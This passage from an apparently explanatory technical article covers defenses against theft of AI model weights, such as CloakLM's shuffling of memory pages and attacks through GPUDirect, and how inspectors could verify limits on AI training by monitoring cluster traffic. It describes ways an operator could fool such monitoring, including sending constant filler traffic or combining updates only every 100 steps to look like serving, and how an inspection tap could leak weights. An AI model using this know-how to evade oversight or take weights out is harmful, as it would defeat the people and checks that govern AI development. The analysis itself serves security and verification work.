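The test against memory copies was fairly easy to pass because the attack tried page orders one by one until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB piece of a model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many for any computer to try.

A cleverer attacker might not have to, because weights on neighbouring pages may have similar statistics, which could help to match them. If the company had built its model from a public one, the attacker could also compare each page with the public version. CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted, so a thief who copies the memory has all of them and can spend years trying to reassemble them. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy.

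CloakLM would probably help much less against a stolen remote key. The network card would look up the scattered pages and return their contents in the right order. The layers would still be in a random sequence, but each would arrive intact. This applies only if the program has registered the memory that holds its weights, as it might to load them directly from another server.

The program would also have to repeat registration every time CloakLM moved the weights. The meaningless bus traffic could interfere with GPUDirect RDMA, which uses the same PCIe connections. The tests used one or two GPUs and did not measure transfers between servers, so they do not show how much a larger system would slow down.

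Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the company's own operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because such attackers can look up where the pages are. They also leave out training, leaks through timing or power use, and data left in memory after a program ends. They suggest using CloakLM alongside confidential computing, which does not encrypt what is stored in GPU memory.

Like the experiments with forged packets and altered GPU page tables, these attacks took place on machines that researchers controlled. They show what a thief might be able to do, but not whether anyone has stolen a model through GPUDirect or how common such thefts might be.

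### What an outside inspector could learn

If governments agreed to limit the training of large AI models, each would want to check what the others' clusters were doing. They could tap the network between servers and measure the traffic, or restrict the network so that the servers could not train a large model together.

GPUDirect makes little difference to model theft or outside inspection. The same data crosses the cable whether the network card reads it from GPU memory or from a staging buffer in host memory. Losing host logs matters less to an inspector than to an operator, because the inspected party controls the host and could falsify the logs. The inspector therefore needs equipment on the cables or switches.

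Training can produce a distinctive pattern of network traffic. Suppose many groups of servers each hold a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and train it on different data. After every step, the groups combine their updates, which are 140 GB per group at two bytes per parameter. With the usual method, each group sends nearly 280 GB. If a step takes 20 seconds, the inspector sees a burst of the same size every 20 seconds, day and night, whereas traffic from a model that serves users should rise and fall with demand.

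Volume alone is a poor guide, as some rough estimates show. The two serving examples assume 10,000 tokens per second:

| Activity | Data sent between servers | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with updates combined every step | 280 GB every 20 seconds | 112 Gb/s |
| Training, with updates combined every 100 steps | 280 GB every 2,000 seconds | 1.1 Gb/s |
| Serving a model split between two servers | 16 KB per token | 1.3 Gb/s |
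| Serving a model with sub-networks on many servers | 3.2 MB per token | 260 Gb/s |

The last row is for a model that sends 7 KB to each of eight sub-networks in each of 58 layers, and it produces more traffic than the ordinary training run. A developer who combined updates only every 100 steps might get a somewhat worse model, but the average traffic would look like that of a modest service. The traffic would still come in bursts unless the developer spread it out.

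A bandwidth limit avoids some of this guesswork. If the inspector capped the connection between groups at 1 Gb/s, sending 280 GB would take 37 minutes, instead of about 6 seconds at 400 Gb/s. Training with 20-second steps would spend nearly all its time waiting, but each group could still serve any model that fitted on its own servers. However, a developer who combined updates every 100 steps and kept calculating while the data moved would lose only about a tenth of the speed. Preventing that would require a much lower cap, which would restrict more legitimate work.

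### Encryption and links between GPUs

Encryption does little to prevent the kind of analysis above, because the volume, timing and destination of the traffic stay visible. But it stops the inspector from checking whether a burst contains training updates, a copy of a model or random numbers. A cluster's operator could exploit this by sending filler at a constant rate to make training and serving look the same, though the filler would use bandwidth that the real work might need.

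An inspector could check the content of encrypted traffic by keeping random samples and later asking the operator to decrypt them. The operator would also have to repeat the calculation that produced each sample, on a machine that both sides trusted. Small numerical differences between runs would make an exact match difficult, and the operator might be unwilling to reveal even a sample of the model.

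NVLink connections between GPUs are a more basic obstacle, because a tap on the network cables cannot record their traffic. A job that fits in one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack might send almost nothing over the network cables. To check such a job, the inspector would need measurements from the NVLink switches, or an agreed limit on how many GPUs NVLink may connect.

The tap could become a way to steal the model. If it copied unencrypted traffic to the inspector's computers, it would also copy any weights that crossed the cable. An exit limit can help here too. A tap that reported only traffic counters would send out about 1.4 GB a day from a cluster with 1,024 ports. If its output were capped at that rate, someone who tampered with it would need nearly two years to extract a terabyte of weights.
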